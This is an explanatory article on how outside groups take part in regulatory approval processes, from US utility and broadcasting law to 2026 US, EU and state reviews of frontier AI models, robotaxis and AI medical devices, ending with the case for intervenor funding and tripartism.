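# Public-interest participation in the approval of advanced AI systems

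## Approval processes and the gap between developers and the public

Many governments require companies to get permission before doing something that could cause serious harm, such as marketing a medicine, building a power station or storing waste at a nuclear site. An approval process is a review after which a public authority allows, limits or blocks the release or use of a technology. Governments may require the review by law or obtain it through pressure. They have begun to extend such reviews to advanced AI systems.

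Every approval process involves a developer, the company that builds the system and seeks approval (called the applicant in utility and environmental cases), and a regulator, the authority that decides. Public-interest participation means anyone else taking part, usually through an outside group, which is an organisation or person that speaks for consumers, residents, workers or another public interest. Most of the relevant law and vocabulary comes from American and Canadian regulation of broadcasting, power plants and utility prices, where the basic difficulty has been familiar since the 1960s. The developer has its own money, specialists and data, while the public may have no representative even when it has far more at stake in total.

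### From application to appeal

Most approval processes have five steps. The developer files an application describing the product and its intended use. It supplies evidence, such as trial results, safety analyses or accounts, and others may add their own where the rules allow. The regulator's staff then review the material, ask for more and sometimes hold a hearing. The regulator decides, often with conditions. Finally, someone who objects may appeal to a court. The court usually checks whether the regulator followed the law and had evidence for its conclusion, without reassessing the technical judgement.

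What an outsider can achieve depends heavily on the form of the review. *Public Participation in Administrative Proceedings* (Gellhorn, 1972) sorts US federal proceedings into four types that fall between notice-and-comment rulemaking and trial-type hearings. In the first, an agency publishes a tentative rule, invites views, reconsiders and issues a final version, usually without questioning witnesses. In the second, which agencies use for many licences and for utility prices, witnesses testify and lawyers cross-examine them. The regulator then decides on the record, meaning the evidence and argument that participants have submitted. An objection left off the record carries no weight in the decision, and a court may later refuse to hear it.

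### What an outsider may do

Public comment is the weakest form of participation. Anyone may submit a written or spoken statement, and the regulator is required at most to consider and answer it. Commenters cannot question the developer or demand its data. Members of an advisory body have a somewhat stronger role, because they see the papers the regulator sends them and can ask questions before they vote on their advice. However, the regulator usually chooses the members and may reject their advice.

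An outsider can petition a regulator to take up a matter it has left alone, for example by asking it to hold a hearing or withdraw a permit. Gellhorn noted that anyone may petition a US federal agency, but that the agency need not admit the petitioner to any hearing that follows. Petitions still had some force. By 1972 outside groups had sued several agencies for failing to act, and the agencies had to explain their inaction.

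A regulator can go further and admit an outside group to a case as a party, known as an intervenor. In a 1970 case about hearings on state welfare programmes, the court listed nine rights for the welfare recipients' organisation that it admitted. The organisation could appear through a lawyer, attend the conference before the hearing, agree on facts with the other side and make an opening statement. It could also present evidence, call witnesses, cross-examine other parties' witnesses, argue orally, and submit written briefs with proposed findings. Gellhorn added discovery, the right to obtain information from other parties before the hearing. He also thought that intervenors should normally join settlement talks, since the agency and the company could otherwise settle the case to the intervenors' disadvantage.

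These rights have limits. In *Public Participation in Administrative Hearings* (1971), ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, advised against letting an intervenor set the scope of the issues. A regulator can also admit a group to argue only one question. In a case against the tyre maker Firestone, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, let a consumer group argue only about whether the proposed order protected the public well enough.

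The last stage is an appeal in court, and the right to appeal can depend on what the outsider did earlier. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled on a licence to store up to 40,000 tons of highly radioactive waste in west Texas. The state of Texas had sent comments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local company, had asked to intervene, and the commission had refused. The Court held by six votes to three that neither could challenge the licence, because the governing statutes allow only a "party" to appeal, meaning the applicant or a successful intervenor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers had had "ample opportunity" to raise their concerns before the commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Back Temporary Texas Nuclear Waste Storage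 Site* (2025). Other US statutes let anyone harmed by a decision go to court. But where the law follows the nuclear pattern, a group that only comments cannot appeal, and a regulator that refuses a group party status also removes most of the group's later options.

### What outside groups lack

Stronger participation rights cost more to use. Gellhorn estimated, from interviews with agency staff and lawyers, that legal fees were about $4,000 for a simple transport tariff case and $40,000 for a formal rule at the Food and Drug Administration. Fees for major licence and price cases often passed $100,000, which is more than $700,000 in today's money. Smaller charges added up. One agency required fifteen copies of every document and another required twenty. A transcript of a long hearing cost several thousand dollars, and a group that could not afford one had to read the public copy in Washington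 during office hours, where most agencies forbade copying.

Cheap copying and the internet have removed much of that last burden. Expertise is harder to get. Specialists charge high fees, and Gellhorn found that even groups with the money had trouble hiring them, because an expert who testifies against an industry risks losing its business. Government scientists had the knowledge but rarely testified for outsiders, since their agencies did not want staff contradicting the official position. Outside groups therefore relied on the occasional sympathiser who would work unpaid.

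The public also has less information than the developer. The developer designed the product, ran the tests and holds the results, so outsiders can often criticise only what it has chosen or been obliged to disclose. The same obstacles arise in AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, name the need for technical expertise and material resources as common barriers for civil society, and treat independent information as a condition for any real challenge to a company's decisions. They are sceptical of consultations run by AI companies, in which the company picks the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible.

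Developers also have an advantage in time and access. A company that files applications year after year knows the officials and the procedure, and its staff attend hearings as part of their jobs, while volunteers take days off work. The legal scholars Komesar and Wagner argue in *The Administrative Process from the Bottom Up* that the gap can also widen during a case, because participants with high stakes can keep increasing the time and money everyone else needs to take part. For example, a company that files another thousand pages of analysis forces its opponents to read and answer them. On this account, a grant to a poor group would not solve the problem, because the better-funded side can always increase the burden again.

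### Why the public does not pay its own way

The public has a lot at stake, so it may seem odd that it does not raise the money to oppose a request. In a hypothetical case, a regulator is about to grant a request that will cost 5 million households $20 each, or $100 million in total. Opposing it properly, with a lawyer and an expert, costs $500,000, or ten cents per household. As a group, the households should clearly pay.

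Each household, however, decides alone. A household that funded the whole case and won would spend $500,000 to save $20. Because no household can save more than $20, the case needs at least 25,000 contributors, even if each gives up its entire saving. A household considering a gift of a few dollars also has reason to hold back, because its gift will almost certainly not decide whether the case goes ahead, and it saves $20 anyway if others pay and win. The uncertain outcome weakens the motive further. If a good case improves the chance of stopping the request by ten percentage points, it is worth $10 million to the households together, twenty times its cost, but only $2 to each.

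Economists call this the free-rider problem, in which people who will enjoy a benefit whether or not they help pay for it have a reason to leave the paying to others. Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that members of a large group will not voluntarily act for their common interest, even if all are rational and agree on the goal, unless someone compels them or separately rewards those who contribute. Small groups can manage it because each member's share of the gain is large. A developer is the extreme case, because a company that would receive the entire $100 million weighs the same $500,000 against the whole sum and could sensibly spend many times as much.

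Utility regulation offers a real example of this problem. Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Intervenor Compensation* (2021), a briefing for state legislators, notes that a customer who intervenes in a price case may spend far more than any increase at issue would cost them, and that the regulator may have less evidence to consider when some interests are not represented. Wisconsin addresses this with a form of the compulsion Olson described. It charges the cost of intervenors to the utilities, which may recover it through customers' bills.

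Taken literally, the theory predicts too much silence, since outside groups do exist. Olson conceded that it explains little about philanthropic and religious organisations, whose supporters act from other motives, and many public-interest groups depend on similar donations. Komesar and Wagner add other exceptions. More people inform themselves when the loss per person is large, and readily available press coverage makes this easier. A subgroup with more to lose may also organise everyone else, though its interests may differ from theirs. Large numbers of people can influence elections, but they have much less influence in a licensing hearing, where the regulator considers evidence, nobody votes, and many people never learn that a case concerning them is under way. For most households in the example, finding out would take more than $20 worth of their time.

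### Dependence on the developer, and regulatory capture

In principle the regulator could make up for the public's absence, since its job is to protect the public. But it relies mostly on the developer's evidence. No agency can repeat every trial or rebuild every safety analysis, and the developer decides which tests to run beyond those the rules require. Valiante and Bogart's review of the law of public participation, *Helping "Concerned Volunteers Working out of Their Kitchens"* (1993), records three explanations that critics gave for agencies' bias toward industry: agencies rely on companies for technical data, need the companies' cooperation to carry out policy, and seldom hear from anyone else.

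Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. Bribery or a revolving door between agency and company sometimes causes it, but Komesar and Wagner see evidence that officials generally try to do their jobs, and they explain lopsided decisions chiefly by who takes part. An honest official who hears only one well-prepared side for months will tend to end up near its position. If Komesar and Wagner are right, replacing the officials would change less than bringing in other participants.

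The problem has sources besides industry. Gellhorn's example was the welfare hearings, where the federal department was supposed to hold states to the law. Both the department and the states had reasons to keep welfare spending down, so neither reliably represented the recipients. An agency's staff must also combine many interests into one position, which can leave out a minority interest.

### How the law opened the door

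Until the 1960s, US agencies and courts mostly limited participation in their proceedings to people with a direct legal or economic interest. Two court decisions changed that. In 1965 a federal appeals court ruled that conservation groups could contest the licence for a power plant at Storm King on the Hudson River because their interest in scenery and recreation counted. In 1966 another appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission to let church groups and local residents oppose the renewal of a Mississippi television licence. The commission had offered to hear them only as complainants and witnesses, but the judges held that viewers could take part as parties. The commission then made them carry the burden of proof, and the court reversed it again in 1969.

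Roger Cramton, who chaired the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), argued in *The Why, Where and How of Broadened Public Participation* (1972) that wider participation would improve agencies' decisions and give them greater legitimacy. He thought that agencies "rarely respond to interests that are not represented in their proceedings". In 1975 the legal scholar Richard Stewart described a change in the courts. Valiante and Bogart summarise his thesis as being that judges had once checked mainly that agencies stayed within their powers, and now also checked that every affected interest had a fair hearing, on the assumption that there is no single public interest for officials to discover. In Canada, the Berger inquiry into gas pipelines through the Mackenzie Valley set the example. From 1974 it gave about $1.7 million, out of a total cost of $4.8 million, to Aboriginal organisations,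 an environmental group, northern towns and businesses so that they could take part.

Valiante and Bogart group the claimed advantages of public participation under three headings: fairness, better decisions and accountability. Fairness gives people affected by a decision a right to a hearing. Decisions should improve because outsiders bring facts and viewpoints that the developer has no reason to supply. A regulator that has visibly weighed every interest is more accountable, so even the losers have grounds to accept the result as legitimate. The fairness argument holds whether or not participation changes anything, but the argument for better decisions depends on results, and in 1972 its best support was a handful of cases. In the Storm King case, the court that had sent the project back in 1965 later upheld the licence, but found that five more years of investigation had led the commission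 to re-examine the whole project and modify it.

Opponents replied that agency staff already represent the public and that extra parties would overwhelm the hearings. Gellhorn found no sign that extra parties had done so. But their numbers were small partly because the expense of taking part kept most of the public out, which was awkward for the reformers. In the television case, the judges had calmed fears of too many participants by observing that this expense would always hold people back.

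In December 1971, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that agencies admit intervenors more freely, cut the price of transcripts and experiment with lending out their experts. The last recommendation passed by 27 votes to 24. Members rejected a proposal that agencies try out ways of helping with legal expenses, the largest cost. John Buggs, a member who had supported the proposal, objected that consumer groups, unlike businesses, cannot pass on the cost of a hearing. He said the conference had recognised a right to take part and then placed "a means test" on using it.

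## Where AI systems face approval today, and what outsiders may do

The participation rights that reformers won in the 1960s and 1970s cover formal proceedings, in which a company applies, a regulator compiles a record and a court can check the result. Reviews of advanced AI systems often lack one or more of those elements. Since June 2026 the US government has reviewed frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, although no statute requires the reviews and the government has not published its rules for them. The European Union has a detailed statute, but it lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own products. Outsiders have clearer rights over some narrower products, such as California's robotaxis, because an established regulator approves them under procedures it already used for other industries.

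### The US federal review of frontier models

In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump issued on June 2. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. It also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

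Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both for 19 days, until July 1. During the suspension, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. The company said it had previewed the model for the government, limited the release at the government's request, and told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

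In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework and declined to make it public. Participation is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argues that it is voluntary in name only because the export controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. The Center infers this threat from the timing, and OpenAI has not said that it feared the same treatment. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Whatever OpenAI's motive, it held a model back at the government's request and launched it broadly after the government agreed, which amounts to an approval process.

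The White House has since asked for more. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### What outsiders can see, say and challenge

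An ordinary approval starts with an application that outsiders can usually read in part, but the public does not know what makes a frontier model subject to review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) lists other things the government has not defined, including when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when the time runs out. The benchmarks are classified. About 100 organisations have early access to models under the scheme, and the government has not published how it chose them. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that assesses AI models, to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. Most of what outsiders know about the GPT-5.6 review therefore comes from OpenAI and the press.

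The government has not opened a comment period on any model. Outsiders can still write to officials, as several senators did to request information about the framework, and can seek documents under the Freedom of Information Act. However, the law's exemptions for classified material and trade secrets would cover much of a review led by an intelligence agency.

Challenging a decision is harder still. The current export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the general law on public comment and court review of agencies. A company directly harmed by such a decision can appeal inside the Commerce Department, and a court could still hear a claim that the department had violated the Constitution. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI agreed to a request and the government issued no order. That left no decision to take to court, either for a customer who wanted the model sooner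 or for a safety group that thought the government had cleared it too quickly.

Universities, health systems and banks build on frontier models. De Mooy points out that Anthropic's customers lost a critical supplier in June without warning, published criteria or a known path to reinstatement.

Defenders of this secrecy could argue that publishing the tests would help people misuse the models. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and that security review before release is reasonable in principle. But the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise announce which capabilities trigger a review without revealing how it measures them. De Mooy also wants the government to give written reasons for each outcome and to set a maximum review period,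 after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power.

Most of these reforms would protect the developer by giving it an explanation and an appeal to another government authority. The public would get yearly statistics on the number, length and results of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction. The Center for American Progress similarly asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. It worries about favouritism, for example that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. Disclosure would help to expose such abuse, but it would not give a consumer or safety group the right to put its own evidence before the reviewers.

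State laws supply some of the missing information. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises them in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws require developers to disclose and check what they do, but the states do not approve models before release.

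### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace the informal system with a statute. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier models. According to Hashim and colleagues, who write the newsletter *Transformer*, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

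Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Under the bill, the largest developers would hire independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to check developers' safety practices. The bill would not set binding federal safety standards.

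Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so this bill comes closest to a conventional licence. It too relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start after 18 months, but the secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately.

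None of the three is law. Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) writes of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. The next Congress may therefore start from different texts.

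### Outsiders' rights in the bills

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed published procedure. It would require the regulator to make its rules under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, the general statute on federal rulemaking, so anyone could comment on a proposed rule. Any interested person could also petition the regulator to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

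These rights would let a consumer group argue over the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, the conditions for licensing a verification organisation, and which changes to a model require a fresh assessment, since the rules would settle all three. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending. The regulator could raise these thresholds by rule but could not lower them, so a group that thought the bill missed a dangerous developer would have to ask Congress to change it rather than petition the regulator.

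Outsiders would also gain information. Large developers would publish their safety frameworks and a redacted version of each yearly audit, and every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the time it released the model. Members of the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, to the regulator. The regulator would have to review every incident report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public.

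A review of a particular model would offer outsiders much less. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The summary mentions no hearing for anyone else and no money for outside participants.

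This arrangement protects a developer when the government acts against it, but gives an outside group no way to object when the government does nothing. General administrative law would not help much. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for refusing to act against the drugs used. The Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. A group that asked for an emergency order and was refused would face the same presumption. It could turn to a state attorney general, since the July bill lets attorneys general who sign up for the developers' reports sue over breaches of the reporting rules. Section 4 gives the US Attorney General, but not outside groups, a right to intervene in those cases.

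The bill's scope would also limit outsiders. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Evidence about discrimination, lost jobs or harm to one user would fall outside it. The central test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can estimate parts of that balance, but how much risk to accept for a given benefit is a question of values, and consumers, workers and residents might reasonably disagree with a developer about it. The bill would leave the assessment to a verification organisation that the developer has hired.

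Trahan's revision seems to change little of this. Its reported changes concern state law, safety incidents and AI systems that help to build their successors. The revision would preserve state laws that protect people more strongly than the federal one, according to a November 19 summary described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version would have displaced new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Outsiders would benefit indirectly, because they could still campaign at the state level for rights that Congress had not granted. The same article describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

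The MONITOR Act would give outsiders something more definite to contest, because the government would decide on each model before release. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a person harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a court to review it unless a statute rules that out, but harm can be hard to show. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the FDA's rules on the drug mifepristone, because the doctors neither prescribed nor used it and could not show that the rules had injured them. A developer whose application failed could easily show an injury, but a group worried about a new model's possible effects on the general public would have the same problem as the doctors.

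The most useful right the SAFE AI Act would give outsiders applies after an incident, when developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. A company whose network a model had broken into could sue without first persuading a regulator. The sponsors have also invited comments on their draft, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Beyer as asking experts and safety leaders for "constructive feedback". Commenting is a chance to influence the statute, but it is separate from any right to take part in the reviews the statute would create.

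Outside groups have put little emphasis on such rights. Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation and freedom for states to go further (letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI 2026). They did not ask for a role in reviews of particular models. Their priorities make sense if no binding review exists yet, since a right to take part in a voluntary one would be worth little. But Congress may read the letter as a sign that independent testing would satisfy them.

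Representative Pramila Jayapal has suggested putting public representatives on the boards of AI companies. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a public charter, renewable every ten years, and federal approval before it released a high-risk system. Its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Directors see internal documents that an intervenor might never obtain, but they can be outvoted, and company law normally requires them to keep what they learn confidential. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

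### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, publicly defines most of what the US review leaves undefined. The Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which checks them against its rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Some high-risk systems are products that already need outside testing under EU law, including some medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others serve purposes listed in the Act's third annex, which include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task.

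A notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national government, usually assesses AI in products such as medical devices as part of the product's ordinary approval. For nearly every use on the annex's list, the developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. The exception is biometric systems, whose developers may do this only if they have followed recognised technical standards, and otherwise need a notified body. So a company can put most high-risk software for hiring or education on the market without any authority's approval, and outsiders have no proceeding to join.

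The public gets information and a remedy afterwards. Developers must register most listed systems in a public EU database and describe their purpose, but entries for policing and migration systems go into a restricted section. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on sale. Complainants need not have suffered any harm, so this route is open to many more people than a lawsuit in the United States. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a person can go to court if an authority ignores their complaint for three months. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects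 them, and consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can fine the developer and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a specific right to complain about its developer. Civil society groups have no equivalent right in that part of the Act, although some helped to draft the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance.

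The Commission also appoints outsiders to an advisory forum. Article 67 calls for a balance between industry, small companies, civil society and academic researchers. The forum must meet at least twice a year, can write opinions and recommendations, and publishes an annual report. It advises on how the Commission and member states apply the Act in general, but has no part in deciding whether a given system complies. A separate scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission that a particular model may pose a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model itself.

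The EU AI Act's ban on certain practices took effect in February 2025, its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but technical standards were behind schedule and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament and the Council of member states then agreed on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the rules apply, someone who complains that a hiring system fails the high-risk requirements will usually be unable to point to a legal duty to meet them.

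### Robotaxis and medical devices

A robotaxi service in California needs two separate approvals. One comes from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless vehicles on public roads. The department took public comments when it wrote its rules, but individual applications mainly involve only the department and the manufacturer. A manufacturer may ask for a hearing if the department refuses or suspends a permit. The public can read the collision reports that companies file.

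Outsiders have more opportunity to participate at the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether the company may carry passengers. Under a framework the commission adopted in November 2020, a company that wants to charge for driverless rides submits a passenger safety plan and an advice letter, a type of request that utilities also use. Anyone may file a protest within 20 days. The protest must show a defect in the request, such as a legal violation or a material error, and cannot simply dispute the policy behind the framework. The commission's staff then draft a resolution, others may comment on it, and the commissioners vote in public. A party that loses can ask for a rehearing and then petition the state courts, as San Francisco did after the commission let robotaxis expand there in 2023.

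Protesters pay their own costs. California repays intervenors who help the same commission decide utility cases, and routinely covers their experts on electricity prices. But the statute applies only to formal proceedings about electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, so a group with an expert on vehicle safety would have to raise the money itself.

The FDA reviews AI medical devices, and its list of authorised AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 by mid-2025. Nearly all of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency generally keeps a pending 510(k) confidential. It publishes the decision, and usually a summary of the evidence, only after it has cleared the device, so outsiders cannot comment in time to affect the result. They can file a citizen petition afterwards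 asking the agency to change its decision. The agency has 180 days to respond, but it may respond only that it needs more time.

The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may send an application to an advisory panel, which usually meets in public, sets aside time for anyone to speak, and includes a nonvoting consumer representative. After the decision, the agency publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, and an interested person has 30 days to petition for review of the decision. Few AI devices have gone through this process. The FDA can also approve a plan for changes to an AI device in advance, and the company may then make those changes without a new submission. As a result, later versions of the software can reach patients without a new decision for outsiders to contest.

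### The regimes compared

The table covers the regimes above that already operate, the EU rules for listed high-risk uses (which will apply from December 2027), and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the American proposals. The table's last column includes people the developer or the government pays to examine a system.

| Regime | Who decides | What the public can see | Who may comment | Who may appeal | Who is paid to take part |
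|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review of frontier models, 2026 | Federal agencies and the White House | No official criteria or results; company statements and press reports | No formal process | The developer, against an export-control decision; no route against an informal request | No published provision |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | Commerce Department, for emergency orders | Safety frameworks, model reports and audits, with redactions | Anyone on rules; anyone may report an incident | The developer, against an emergency order | Auditors and verification organisations hired by developers |
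| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The developer; a notified body for some biometric systems | Database entries for most systems | No process before release; anyone may complain afterwards | An appeal procedure exists for notified bodies' decisions | Notified bodies, by the developer |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No approval before release; the Commission can restrict or recall | Summary of training content; list of models with systemic risk | Advisory forum on general questions; companies using the model may complain | The developer, in the EU courts | No provision for outside groups |
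| California robotaxis | Department of Motor Vehicles for vehicles; Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | Advice letters, draft resolutions and collision reports | Anyone, by a protest to the commission within 20 days | Parties, by rehearing and then state courts; the manufacturer, by a department hearing | No repayment for protesters |
| FDA, 510(k) clearance | FDA staff | Decision and summary, after clearance | No process before clearance; anyone may petition afterwards | The company; others in court if they can show injury | No provision for outside groups |
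| FDA, premarket approval | FDA, sometimes after a panel's advice | Panel meetings; data summary after the decision | Anyone, at a panel's public session | Interested persons, by petition within 30 days; those harmed, in court | Panel members, by the FDA |

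## The case for paying outside groups to take part as parties

No current review of AI systems pays outside groups to take part as parties. Supporters of such payments think a right to question the developer's witnesses is of little use to a group that cannot afford a lawyer to ask the questions or an expert to suggest them. They propose intervenor funding, which a group receives before or during a case, and intervenor compensation, which repays a group's costs afterwards, usually only if the group contributed to the decision.

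Supporters of funding argue that untested claims in the record tend to stand, and that the regulator's staff may not know how a decision would affect a particular town or group of customers. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the energy organisation Gridworks, examines American programmes and adds an argument about fairness. Utilities recover the cost of their lawyers and experts through customers' bills, so customers already pay for one side of the case. EDF has a stake in the argument because it supports community witnesses in such cases, but the point about bills holds regardless.

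Supporters often want the developer to pay. Valiante and Bogart argue that because the developer stands to gain from approval, it should cover the expenses of those who help the regulator reach a better decision.

### Why a third party makes capture harder

The best-known theory behind this position comes from *Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ayres and the criminologist Braithwaite, who developed it further in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They start with a regulator that deals with the same company year after year. Both sides gain if the company respects the purpose of the rules and the regulator overlooks technical breaches, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The political scientist John Scholz had illustrated this with a pollution rule, giving the tons of sulphur removed and the company's costs each year.

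| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The company saves money by evading, and the regulator removes more sulphur by enforcing strictly, whatever the other does. If they met only once, they would end up with 75 tons removed at a cost to the company of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. Repeated dealings can keep them at the better result, because each can punish the other's cheating the next time.

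Ayres and Braithwaite worry that the same familiarity encourages capture. When the same inspectors visit the same few companies, trust grows, but so does each company's chance of winning the inspectors over. A captured regulator stays flexible even when the company evades, so 50 tons are removed and it costs the company only $1 million. Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion, but both measures also make useful cooperation harder.

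Under tripartism, a public interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third participant. The group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations with the company, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. A company that has won over the regulator must also win over the group, because the group can go to court alone. Suppose, extending Scholz's example, that winning over either one costs $1.2 million. Without the group, winning over the regulator would be worth the price, because it would cut the company's costs from $3 million to $1 million. With the group, the company would have to spend $2.4 million to save the same $2 million. Each extra group would raise the price further without increasing the saving, and some campaigners will refuse any offer.

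A company may win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore require that other groups be able to contest the group's place, since appointing another watchdog to watch the first would only move the problem up a level. They borrow the idea from economics, where some theorists had argued that even a few sellers will keep prices down if rivals can easily enter the market. Similarly, a group has reason to stay faithful if its members and rivals can see the deals it makes and can replace it. One of the two had seen something like this in the early 1980s at Australia's federation of consumer organisations, which could send representatives to only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time. The federation sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which signalled that it might still join.

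This leaves the problem of who picks the group. *Tripartism* mentions two proposals from other scholars. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would admit, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, and the state would admit the groups that collected the most.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that legal rights alone do little for a weaker party, which needs resources to hire competent consultants. Their theory therefore supports funding, although they do not specify a scheme.

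An obvious objection is that a group with these powers would obstruct everything. Scholz found, across 34 American states, that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by complaints per worker, which may rise because enforcement is poor and are very different from formal participation. They expect exclusion to make groups more hostile. A group that cannot see the evidence cannot tell an honest company from a cheating one, so its safest choice is to oppose both.

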